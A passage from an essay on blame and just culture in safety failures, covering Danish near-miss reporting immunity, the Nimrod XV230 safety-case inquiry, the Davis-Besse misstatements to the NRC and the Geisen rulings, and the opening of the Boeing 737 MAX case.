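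The 65-fold rise overstates the increase in serious reports. Reports of losses of separation rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. All 15 earlier reports therefore seem to have been losses of separation, and the other 930 or so in the first year covered things that controllers had hardly reported before, such as technical faults and small deviations from procedure. Pilots, who already had a voluntary reporting system without legal protection, increased their reports by more than 75 per cent. A rise of between 75 per cent and a tripling, which is still large, is probably a better guide to the effect on events that people already thought worth reporting.

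Immunity may not have caused all of the increase in reports. Denmark made reporting compulsory when it introduced immunity, so some people may have reported to avoid a fine. Naviair also set up a new department with six investigators and recording specialists, briefed its controllers at length, introduced electronic forms and told people what had come of their reports. The figures come from the organisations that ran the system, and they compare Denmark before and after all these changes, without a similar country that made only one of them. They show that a package including immunity can bring out a great deal of information, but not how much of the effect was due to immunity.

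They also do not show that flying became safer. The Danish regulator's paper gives no accident figures, and its definition of a reportable occurrence excludes accidents. GAIN Working Group E call a rise in reports a healthy sign and warn that a low number does not prove an operation safe. That is sensible, but it means that the number of reports cannot be used to measure safety. The better evidence of a benefit is that the regulator used the reports to find many cases in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway in use, and that it and the service providers acted on them. It is unknown whether this prevented a collision, and Denmark has so few accidents that finding out would take many years of data.

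The Danish law protects reports of near misses but not of accidents, so it would not have protected someone in Vaught's position. It would protect a nurse who typed "VE", took out vecuronium, noticed in time and reported the mistake. If an earlier nurse at Vanderbilt had made that mistake and felt safe enough to report it, the hospital might have changed the cabinet before Murphey arrived. A prosecution after a death could discourage such reports unless the law states clearly that near misses will be treated differently.

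## The Nimrod safety case: a flawed sign-off and the people named for it

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had rated that fire hazard as tolerable in a safety review completed the year before. The inaccurate sign-off took about four years to produce and three organisations approved it, whereas RaDonda Vaught made her error in a few minutes. Nobody has shown that those who approved the review knew the aircraft was unsafe. An official inquiry still criticised ten people by name, in a report that also recommended a just culture.

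### The fire and the hazard behind it

XV230 was a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and had been in service since 1969. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, described its last flight in a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Soon after XV230 refuelled in the air over Helmand, the crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning almost together. The cabin lost pressure within a minute. The pilots turned towards Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning a passing Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode. The crew could not reach the fire, which was in a part of the lower fuselage with no suppression system.

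Fuel had come into contact with a cross-feed duct, which carried air at around 400 degrees through a compartment where fuel could collect. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended it in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in through the joints. The next most likely source was a leaking coupling between fuel pipes.

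If the fuel did overflow, the valve and the duct would both have been working as designed, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the MOD set up after the accident. A mechanic inspecting XV230 that morning would therefore have found no faulty part. The danger was a latent condition in the aircraft's layout, and the best chance of finding it was to study which systems sat next to each other.

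### What the safety case got wrong

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The approach spread in Britain after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, saw a safety case as a way for an operator to demonstrate to itself that its work was safe. From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for military aircraft, including old ones.

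The Nimrod safety case stated that a fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment, which had neither. It also stated that the duct was in use only when the engines were starting, though crews routinely used it in flight to supply the air conditioning. It relied on insulation that had gaps and was in poor condition in places. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. According to the Military Aviation Authority, there had been 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft were having one a fortnight.

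People who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of this in an afternoon. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

### Who approved it, and what they had read

BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturers, did the first two phases of the work. According to the summary of Haddon-Cave's findings reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" (unresolved) and 30 per cent "unclassified" (not assigned a level of risk). The fire hazard from the duct, H73, was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave its customer the misleading impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose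 how many hazards remained.

Haddon-Cave held three BAE managers mainly responsible: Chris Lowe, the chief airworthiness engineer; Richard Oldfield, who led the task; and Eric Prince, the flight systems and avionics manager. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that Lowe said he had kept only a "top level" eye on the work, but that Haddon-Cave concluded he had been closely involved.

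This is the part of the case closest to falsification. According to Haddon-Cave, the managers knew the analysis was incomplete and let the customer think otherwise. They also seem to have believed that the aircraft was safe, so they were hiding unfinished work rather than a known danger. BAE's reports listed the open hazards, so a customer who read them carefully would have seen that the analysis was incomplete. No court has tested whether any of this amounted to dishonesty.

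QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, where its representatives asked no intelligent questions. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave criticised Martyn Mahy, the task manager, who either signed or approved the signing, and Colin Blagrove, the technical assurance manager, who was supposed to prevent inappropriate sign-offs. QinetiQ had never clarified its role, and the MOD had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case.

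An independent adviser who signs off a piece of work normally vouches that it is sound and that somebody has checked it. QinetiQ's staff may well have believed the work was sound, but they were in a position to know that nobody there had checked it properly. Someone who has not opened a report has few reasonable grounds for believing its contents, so it would be generous to call this sign-off a good-faith error.

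The customer was the MOD's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, led by Group Captain George Baber. Wing Commander Michael Eagles was supposed to manage the safety case but, according to Haddon-Cave, handed it over "wholesale" to Frank Walsh, a civilian safety manager with too little experience. The team did not read BAE's reports carefully. It accepted them, Haddon-Cave said in 2017, "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". It then had to assess the hazards BAE had left open, and it rated H73 as tolerable.

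Haddon-Cave found that Walsh had assessed hazards in a "slapdash" way and had covered over his mistakes when he realised he had missed things. He also found that Baber had not taken reasonable care before signing off the project. Baber relied on a team that had not checked the work, a contractor that had not finished it and an adviser that had not read it. The findings do not suggest that he knew the fire hazard was intolerable.

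All three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989 and the RAF had been flying the fleet much harder since the late 1990s. In November 2004, before the project team had finished its work on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

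The assumption also weakened every layer of defence at once, and each signer could take comfort from the others. Approval by three organisations therefore provided little more protection than approval by one, and perhaps less, because a signer with nobody else to rely on might have read the reports.

### How safety cases turn into paperwork

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod safety case was typical of military safety cases, which he said had created a culture of "paper safety". Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long safety cases, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether the consultants had followed the process, but seldom whether the argument was any good. The finished document sat on a shelf. The full Nimrod safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at BAE's site in Chadderton.

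One problem with safety cases is that their authors start with the conclusion. In goal-structured notation, a popular way of drawing a safety case, the top box contains a claim such as "the system is safe". Below it are smaller claims, each leading to evidence. Haddon-Cave warned that this can become self-fulfilling, because the author looks for support for the top claim instead of reasons it might be false. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York University, describes authors who claim that they have acceptably mitigated every identified hazard and simply refer the reader to the hazard log. In the Nimrod's case, 40 per cent of the hazards were still open.

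Lord Cullen had already heard much the same criticisms of railway safety cases at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, which reported in 2001, the year BAE began work on the Nimrod safety case. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails and rarely asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

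Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases". The services and their regulator would write them in-house, keep them short, and give the people who flew and maintained the aircraft a major part in the work. He agreed with Kelly and Kelly's colleague John McDermid that the authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" and show where they are not yet controlled well enough. This would probably have made a difference at the Nimrod handover, because a signer can easily approve a statement that an aircraft is safe without reading further, but must at least look at a list of remaining risks before accepting it.

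### Cuts, reorganisation and the project team

Haddon-Cave traced the project team's failings partly to the top of the MOD. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of his report, describes how a 1998 government defence review led to years of savings and reorganisation. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported aircraft in service, had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in about five years while Britain was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq. The MOD abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF, and full airworthiness audits lapsed. The MOD also removed the tier of senior officers directly above Baber in the chain of airworthiness authority. Baber told Haddon-Cave that his superiors sometimes failed to supervise him and that he felt "abandoned".

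In July 1998 a team from the RAF's flight safety inspectorate warned the MOD of low manning, declining experience and an overstretched Nimrod force, and called for highly attentive management. The team's concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The fleet then had to fly longer than planned because its replacement was late. Without those delays, XV230 would probably have been out of service by September 2006.

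Haddon-Cave wrote that these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and Eagles, "whilst not excusing" them. They explain some failures better than others. An overworked officer with nobody above him might well delegate too much, and a civilian who lacked experience and had no one to ask might well misjudge a hazard. Overwork is a poorer explanation for signing something unread, because a busy person can still decline to sign. The MOD's cuts explain little about QinetiQ or BAE, which were separate companies paid to do the work.

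### The decision to name people

Haddon-Cave's terms of reference, which Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces, included finding where responsibility lay for any failures. Investigators of civil air accidents normally avoid assigning blame. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), published that October, criticised five people from the MOD, three from BAE and two from QinetiQ.

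According to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, he asked whether people had fallen below the standards reasonably expected of them at the time, given their rank, roles and responsibilities. He named them only where he thought it "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest".

Baber might well have passed the substitution test, since almost everyone involved thought the Nimrod was safe anyway. Haddon-Cave instead asked what a group captain in charge of the project ought to have done, so it was no defence that others had the same bad habit. But this standard required him to decide what was reasonable after 14 people had died and the fatal hazard had been identified, which is the kind of judgment by hindsight that Dekker warns about.

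The standard also allowed Haddon-Cave to criticise senior managers, whom decision trees rarely reach. He named General Sir Sam Cowan, who had announced the 20 per cent target as the first Chief of Defence Logistics, for giving too little thought to its effect on safety. He also named Cowan's successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger. Haddon-Cave accepted that Pledger had inherited something of a "poisoned chalice", but thought he should have questioned whether to keep pursuing the target at the same pace. Neither man had signed the safety case, but leaving them out would have limited the list to people much closer to the paperwork and made it easier to blame the accident on those people alone.

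The case for naming Walsh is weaker. Haddon-Cave thought nobody should have put Walsh in charge of the project with so little supervision. He named Walsh mainly for failing to own up to what he had missed, writing that in safety matters there could be "no compromise on openness and honesty". That is a serious charge, and just culture does not protect concealment. But an employer could have dealt with it privately, and the report could have explained Walsh's role just as clearly by calling him the safety manager.

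### The replies

The organisations mostly accepted the findings. WiredGov reported that Bob Ainsworth, the defence secretary, apologised again for the MOD and the RAF on the day of publication. BAE first said the cause of the accident would "never finally be determined", while QinetiQ asked for time to digest the report and promised to learn from it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*. A later company statement, apparently BAE's judging by the work it covers, accepted full responsibility for failings in applying its own procedures and apologised unreservedly.

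Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it, so BAE's first reply was fair, but it does not excuse the errors in the safety case. Whether the fuel came from an overflow or a leaking coupling, it reached a hot duct in a compartment with no fire protection, and the safety case was wrong about both the duct and the protection.

The most detailed defence of the named officers comes from campaigners. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a campaign web page, says that *The Nimrod Review* wrongly dated the failures to 1998. It also complains that the people named had no right of reply. A companion page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, traces the decline in airworthiness to a supply policy that the RAF developed in 1987, and argues that Haddon-Cave disregarded evidence of this.

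These pages are partisan, but Haddon-Cave's own evidence supports them on one point. The inspectors who found an overstretched force in July 1998 were endorsing surveys from the previous two years, so some of the damage came before the cuts he blamed. That would reduce Cowan and Pledger's share of the responsibility, but not that of the people who approved reports they had not read.

The complaint about a right of reply is harder to assess. Baber gave an interview, and Haddon-Cave considered Lowe's account before rejecting it, so at least some of those named had a chance to explain themselves. But the inquiry was not a trial or a disciplinary hearing, and Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance* that it was not even a public inquiry with statutory powers. Someone called incompetent in an official report has few ways to clear their name, whereas a convicted person can appeal.

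### Whether naming discourages candour

Haddon-Cave depended on people who agreed to talk to him. Serving and retired officers criticised the MOD's priorities, some of them anonymously, and ground crew at Kinloss said they were overstretched. Such people may be more guarded with a future inquiry if they have seen what happened to Baber.

Later events give this worry some support. Trish Knight, whose son Ben died in the crash, wrote a book about the search for justice. The Independent's *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* reports that a senior RAF investigator told her Baber had answered "no comment" to every question. Nearly everyone else investigators asked for a statement refused to cooperate.

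Baber spoke to Haddon-Cave before the report and stayed silent afterwards. By then RAF police were considering criminal charges, and a lawyer would probably have advised silence whether or not a report had named him, so the threat of prosecution is a likelier explanation than the naming. Haddon-Cave criticised people for approving work they had not checked and for keeping quiet about gaps, and he named nobody for reporting their own mistake. A mechanic who understood this would have no reason to hide a near miss, though many people will have seen only the headlines.

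No prosecution or public disciplinary action appears to have followed against any of the ten people named. By the time the report came out, Baber had become an air commodore, and he and Eagles were still serving. Cowan and Pledger had retired, and Walsh had left the MOD. According to Knight's account in The Independent, RAF police wrote in a letter that there might be enough evidence to charge a former head of the project team, but the case she hoped for was never brought.

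In Knight's view, there would be justice only when those responsible had been held to account. Haddon-Cave's report provided a kind of accountability by setting out publicly who had done what. But nobody had to answer the findings before a body that could penalise or clear them. Public criticism was therefore the main sanction, and a retired general and a former junior civilian received it in much the same form.

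### A regulator, duty holders and a just culture

The government accepted almost all of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) lists the main subjects of the government's December 2009 response as a new military aviation authority, changes to airworthiness management, and the MOD's relationship with industry.

The Military Aviation Authority regulates all aircraft on the military register. Haddon-Cave wanted it to be independent because the people setting and checking safety rules should not also be responsible for getting aircraft into the air or meeting a savings target. The team that approved the Nimrod safety case was under pressure to save money and keep the fleet available.

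The MOD also introduced duty holders, named individuals who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft in their charge. Haddon-Cave had found responsibility so spread among committees that it was hard to tell who was accountable for anything. With a named duty holder, an investigator no longer has to work this out after an accident. *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)* (Jones and Wilson, 2016) explains that a duty holder must identify and assess the risks, then show that they are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. It covers hazards that arise when one system sits too close to another, the kind that destroyed XV230.

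He also recommended a just culture, as part of a wider safety culture in which people report problems, learn from them and ask awkward questions. The two reforms can support each other, because a duty holder who answers for the risk needs people to be willing to report leaks and near misses.

They can also conflict, because someone who is personally answerable has a motive to demand more paperwork as protection. In 2013 Haddon-Cave warned of "self-preservation" in management and regulation generally, meaning overcautious engineering, responsibility spread as widely as possible, and people using procedure to protect themselves. Naming a duty holder formally prevents responsibility from being spread, but it could encourage overcautious engineering and the defensive use of procedure.

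Evidence on how the reforms have worked is limited. In the same speech, Haddon-Cave said the new regulator was well on the way to becoming a world-class organisation, but he was commending his own recommendations, and the regulator was only a few years old. The regulator's assessment of safety cases is more useful because it is unflattering. Its audits found that people still poorly understood how to develop and use a robust safety case, especially when buying new aircraft and bringing them into service. Too many safety cases collected evidence without an argument connecting it, and equipment teams often led the work, as the Nimrod team had.

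The regulator commissioned research, which reported in 2016, and then revised its rules and guidance. It now tells authors to build a safety case around an argument, start early and keep the case up to date for the life of the aircraft. It did not keep Haddon-Cave's new name for the document, which is now called an "air system safety case". By the regulator's definition, authors must still argue that the aircraft "is safe".

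## Davis-Besse and the Boeing 737 MAX: inaccurate statements to a regulator

In the autumn of 2001 the operator of Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, assured the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that its staff had thoroughly inspected the top of the reactor. The inspections had not been thorough, and acid was eating through the steel. Unlike in the Nimrod case, a criminal court and an NRC tribunal both examined whether an engineering manager, David Geisen, had known that his statements were untrue, and they reached opposite conclusions.

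### Three poor inspections

The federal appeals court that heard Geisen's case set out the history in an opinion, which Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lawyers attached to *NRC Staff's Motion to Strike Portions of David Geisen's Notice* (2010). The water that cools the reactor contains boric acid, which helps to control the nuclear reaction. The water circulates inside a steel vessel whose domed lid, the reactor head, is 6.5 inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles pass through the head and carry the control rods. Stainless steel lines the inside, but the rest of the head is carbon steel, which boric acid corrodes. When coolant leaks out, the water flashes into steam and leaves a deposit of acid.

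Staff could inspect the head only when the plant shut down to refuel, every two years. Insulation sat two inches above the top of the dome, so technicians had to push a camera through 18 small openings around the edge, and they could not see the very top. In 1996 the engineer Prasoon Goyal had one hour for the inspection because of limits on the technicians' radiation exposure. He estimated that he had seen 50 or 60 per cent of the head. He suggested cutting access doors, but the company never did. In 1998 an uneven layer of acid, with some large lumps, covered most of the head.

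By 2000 the deposits were blocking five of the openings. Andrew Siemaszko, the systems engineer in charge that year, had his crew loosen them with hot water and knock off chunks with bars, but thick deposits remained near the top. Siemaszko placed a hold on the reactor until the head was clean. Geisen, who managed design engineering, lifted the hold on the grounds that the crew would finish cleaning before the restart, but they did not.

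After each inspection, staff blamed the acid on leaking flanges above the head, a familiar problem at Davis-Besse. That explanation made each new deposit look ordinary, just as familiarity had made the O-ring problems look ordinary before the Challenger launch. The acid also hid the nozzles, so nobody could rule out a leak from them.

### The letters to the regulator

In 2001 staff at Oconee, a plant of similar design in South Carolina, found cracks running around nozzles instead of along them. The only outward sign was a small acid deposit that looked like popcorn. A nozzle with such a crack could blow out of the head and let the coolant escape. On 3 August the NRC issued a bulletin asking the most susceptible plants, including Davis-Besse, to inspect every nozzle by the end of December or justify waiting. The plants also had to describe their inspections over the previous four years and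 anything that had obstructed them.

Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for the refuelling shutdown due in April 2002. Geisen's supervisor, Steve Moffitt, later testified that stopping in the middle of a fuel cycle would have had "quite severe" consequences, including wasted fuel, extra cost and low morale over a Christmas shutdown.

A contractor, Rodney Cook, coordinated the reply. Siemaszko's first draft claimed that 95 per cent of the nozzles had been inspected in 2000. When Goyal questioned the figure, Siemaszko changed it to a "majority", and when Cook asked what that meant, Siemaszko said 90 per cent. The letter sent to the NRC on 4 September stated that the narrow gap above the head did "not impede visual inspection". Goyal testified that he was uncomfortable signing the internal review sheet because the letter misrepresented how thorough the inspections had been, but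 he signed it. Geisen signed for himself and for Moffitt.

On 28 September the NRC urged the company to shut down the plant by the end of the year. The site vice-president was "very upset", according to Geisen, who then took a larger part in the negotiations. On a call on 3 October he told the NRC that staff had inspected the whole head except five or six nozzles obscured by deposits. On 11 October he helped present a slide with the claim that tapes from 1998 or 2000 showed every nozzle free of popcorn deposits. He realised afterwards that those tapes did not cover the whole head and decided to correct the claim in later submissions.

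The company now relied on the 1996 inspection. Siemaszko, who had not seen the head that year, filled in the 1996 column of a table of nozzles from what other people told him. FirstEnergy's risk analysis assumed that no nozzle had been cracked in May 1996 and that a crack would need seven and a half years to become dangerous, and concluded that the plant could safely run until spring 2002. If the 1996 inspection had missed many nozzles, the company had no basis for assuming that none were cracked then.

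Melvin Holmberg, an expert witness for the prosecution, later went through the tapes and counted the nozzles. His figures differ widely from those the company gave the NRC on 17 October:

| Inspection | Viewed, according to the company (of 69) | Visible on tape, according to Holmberg | Visible well enough to meet the NRC's 2001 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
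| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The comparison in the last column is harsh, because the company claimed only to have "viewed" the nozzles and the NRC set its standard after all three inspections. But neither fact explains why the company reported viewing 45 nozzles when 23 were visible.

On 30 October the company sent photographs that Siemaszko had chosen and Geisen had captioned. Geisen described them as "representative", although they left out the larger piles of acid on the tapes. In one caption he wrote that somebody had verified that a pile of acid was not "active or wet" and so did not threaten the steel. Geisen told investigators that this came from another engineer, Edward Chimahusky, who testified that Geisen had never consulted him about the captions. At his trial Geisen said he had relied on a conversation in which Siemaszko recalled what he had heard from someone else.

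In early December the NRC allowed Davis-Besse to run until 16 February 2002, after the company offered to bring the shutdown forward and inspect every nozzle. The NRC wrote that it had relied on the company's letters. During the shutdown, workers found five cracked nozzles. One of these nozzles moved, and by chance this led the workers to discover a cavity the size of a football. The acid had gone through the carbon steel, leaving only the lining, 0.24 to 0.38 inches thick.

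### Different rules for the company and its employees

American nuclear regulations set a stricter standard for companies than for their staff. Section 50.9 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, *Completeness and accuracy of information*, requires anything a licensee tells the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". It makes no exception for honest mistakes, so a company can break the rule by submitting a wrong figure that everyone involved believed.

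According to eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct*, Section 50.5 forbids employees and contractors to deliberately submit information that they know to be materially incomplete or inaccurate. An engineer who sincerely misreads a tape does not break this rule, though the company may have to pay for the mistake. This division of liability is close to just culture, because it gives the company a reason to check its statements without making every engineer afraid of being wrong.

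"Careless disregard" falls between an honest mistake and a deliberate lie. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has described it as reckless disregard or callous indifference towards one's responsibilities or the consequences of one's actions. The NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014) explains how the agency came to treat it differently for companies and individuals. Since 1982 the NRC's enforcement policy has counted careless disregard as a form of wilfulness, which can make a licensee's violation more serious. In 1990 the agency proposed to discipline individuals for it too, but promised not to pursue "conscientious people" who had merely been negligent. Some commenters objected that the proposal would discourage people from working in the industry, and in 1991 the agency limited the rule for individuals to deliberate misconduct.

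An employee who signs a statement without caring whether it is true can therefore worsen the company's position, but the NRC cannot act against that employee under section 50.5. California's law on safety statements by AI developers has no such gap for the companies it covers. It excuses a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

The industry's objection in 1990 had some merit, because a large plant sends its regulator thousands of figures, and almost any missed check can look callous after an accident. But under the narrower rule, a manager who suspects a statement is wrong has a reason not to check it.

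### Penalties, convictions and an acquittal

In 2005 the NRC proposed to fine FirstEnergy's nuclear company $5.45 million, then the largest penalty in the agency's history. In January 2006 the company entered a deferred-prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, under which prosecutors suspend a criminal case and drop it if the company keeps to the terms. The company paid $28 million and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the regulator.

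The company had dismissed Siemaszko and Goyal in September 2002. Goyal and three other employees signed deferred-prosecution agreements of their own. Prosecutors offered Geisen an agreement that required him to admit knowingly causing false statements to the NRC, and he refused it. A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Cook in January 2006.

Geisen and Cook stood trial together in October 2007. The jury acquitted Cook after three days of deliberation but could not agree on every charge against Geisen. After the judge urged the jurors to keep trying, they convicted him on three of the five counts. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, a $7,500 fine and 200 hours of community service. The probation included four months of home confinement with electronic monitoring, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for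 Lying* (2008).

A jury convicted Siemaszko on three counts in a separate trial. The appeals court upheld the convictions on the same day as Geisen's (Gibbons (2010), in *United States v. Siemaszko*). The NRC's staff had also issued an order against him under section 50.5. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2006), the staff found that he had deliberately given incomplete and inaccurate information in a condition report and a work order. The allegations against him therefore covered plant records that other people at Davis-Besse relied on, as well as the letters.

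Jurors do not give reasons, so one can only guess why they acquitted Cook. The company had hired him to compile its answers to the bulletin, and when he received a vague answer, he asked what it meant. Prosecutors had much more evidence against Geisen, who had lifted Siemaszko's hold on the reactor and had received Goyal's emails.

### What Geisen knew

Geisen admitted at his trial, and in a written agreement before the NRC hearing, that his statements were false. The dispute was over whether he knew this in October 2001.

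Much of the evidence that Geisen knew came from documents. In June 2001 he approved a memorandum in which Goyal acknowledged that acid had impeded the 2000 inspection. In August, while the first letter was being prepared, Goyal emailed him and others that staff could not clean the head through the "mouse holes". Geisen also had a motive, since his superiors badly wanted the plant to stay open. John Martin, a former NRC investigator, gave the most damaging testimony. Martin's handwritten notes of a 2002 interview recorded Geisen saying that he had watched the inspection tapes in August 2001. If so, he had seen the piles of acid before he wrote the captions.

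Geisen replied that he had not watched the tapes himself and had relied in good faith on people with first-hand knowledge, especially Siemaszko. His lawyers pointed out that he had only been copied in on many of Goyal's emails, which were spread over a year, and might not have remembered them when it mattered.

Evidence about a meeting on 8 November supports either view. Allen Hiser, an NRC official, testified that Geisen held the remote control and skipped the parts of the 1996 tape that showed heavy deposits, though Hiser did not know whether he meant to hide them. Geisen said he had played the whole tape. According to Hiser, Geisen also said the 2000 tape was even worse, so he would not bother to show it. Geisen then arranged for Siemaszko to go through the tapes with the NRC the following week. Someone trying to conceal the state of the head would be unlikely to volunteer that the latest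 tape was the worst. But the remark also suggests that Geisen knew by then that the head had been in poor condition, and he did not withdraw the captions he had written nine days earlier.

### The jury and deliberate ignorance

The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Geisen if he had known the statements were false, or if he had shown "deliberate ignorance", meaning that he was aware of a high probability that they were false and deliberately avoided confirming it. The judge added that carelessness, negligence or foolishness was not enough.

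Prosecutors used Geisen's own defence as evidence of deliberate ignorance because, by his own account, he had vouched for facts he had not checked. He had compiled the slide about popcorn deposits before Siemaszko had finished reviewing the tapes. He could not recall speaking to Siemaszko in person about the claim that 65 nozzles had been inspected in 1996. He wrote the captions from memory, without asking anyone who had carried out the inspections.

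Geisen argued on appeal that this amounted to convicting him for what he should have known. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the judge had warned the jury adequately and that the evidence would support a conviction on either ground. The government defended the instruction again at the Supreme Court. Its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Katyal, Moreno and Smeltzer, 2010) cited evidence that Geisen knew there was a high probability that the information was false. His lawyers replied that thousands of middle managers deal with government officials every day and could face prosecution for poor preparation. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

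Their worry is reasonable, because a manager who was too busy to check and one who suspected a problem and chose not to check may leave the same paper trail. Prosecutors had to show that Geisen thought the statements were probably false, and his failure to ask questions does not show that unless he had some reason to doubt them. Goyal's emails, the memorandum and the hold he had lifted could have given him one.

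### The licensing board

In January 2006 the NRC barred Geisen from the nuclear industry for five years, with immediate effect, and he lost his job at another plant, in Wisconsin. He challenged the order before an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board. According to the Board's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011), two of its three members found in 2009, after a five-day hearing, that the NRC's staff had not shown that Geisen more likely than not knew his statements were false.

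The majority gave no weight to Martin's record of the interview. They accepted that Martin was credible, but found the record "irrefutably inconsistent" with other evidence of what Geisen had been doing in August 2001. The third member, Roy Hawkens, thought Geisen must have known, because he had conceded that he read, reviewed, discussed or approved many of the documents describing the poor inspections.

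The NRC's commissioners upheld the board majority's decision in August 2010, six weeks after the appeals court upheld the conviction. They said the board could reasonably have decided the other way.

### Why the results differed

The standard of proof makes the contradiction harder to understand. A jury must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt, while the board only had to find it more likely than not that Geisen knew. If the jury had been sure that he knew, one would expect a board applying a lower standard to agree. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission itself called the outcome an anomaly.

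Deliberate ignorance could explain why the jury convicted Geisen and the board cleared him. Section 50.5 requires actual knowledge, and the NRC's staff conceded that deliberate ignorance does not meet that requirement. The jury gave a general verdict, so it did not have to say whether it had found actual knowledge or deliberate ignorance. If the jurors thought that Geisen had suspected the truth and avoided confirming it, they could convict him, but the board would have to clear him on the same facts. The board therefore refused to treat the conviction as conclusive. The NRC's lawyers had argued that the trial evidence proved actual knowledge, at least for the letter with the photographs, but they could not show that the jury had convicted him on that ground.

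The jury and the board may instead have disagreed about the evidence. A juror who believed Martin's notes would probably have concluded that Geisen knew, but the board's majority rejected the notes. The legal difference makes the two decisions compatible, but nobody outside the jury room can tell whether it explains why they differed.

The appeals did not resolve the disagreement either. The appeals court asked whether any rational jury could have convicted Geisen, and had to resolve conflicts in the testimony in the government's favour. The commissioners asked whether the evidence supported the board's majority. The trial judge had described the case as close, and in such a case both tests were easy to pass, so neither ruling adds much to what is known about Geisen's state of mind. One appeal judge, Gilbert Merritt, did not dispute that the evidence was sufficient but would have ordered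 a new trial. The jury had heard about the deals offered to four government witnesses, but not that Geisen had turned down the same deal. Geisen said his refusal showed that he believed himself innocent.

It therefore remains uncertain whether Geisen falsified anything. But even by his own account, he had little more basis for the caption about the pile of acid than QinetiQ had for signing off the Nimrod reports without reading them. FirstEnergy took much the same view, writing to him that his performance had fallen below its expectations but that he had not engaged in deliberate misconduct.

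The case led the commissioners to order a review of how much knowledge the NRC should have to prove against individuals (Vietti-Cook, *Staff Requirements*). In 2014 the agency proposed adding deliberate ignorance to section 50.5. It dropped the idea the following year because the change would make enforcement more complex and burdensome without enough benefit (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders*, 2015). A later board applied the same demanding test to a manager named Shea, whom the NRC's staff accused of dismissing an employee for raising concerns. The board found too little evidence that he had intentionally broken the rules, according to the law-firm newsletter *Nuclear Employer Alert*. The wording of section 50.5 has not changed since 1998, so a jury and a licensing board could still reach opposite results about the same person.

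### Boeing's silence about MCAS

The criminal case over the Boeing 737 MAX raised a similar question about what one employee knew. The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

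A group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training pilots need before they fly a new version of an aircraft. Boeing wanted the group to require only a computer-based course for the 737 MAX, because simulator sessions would take time and cost airlines money. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, was the group's main contact at Boeing.

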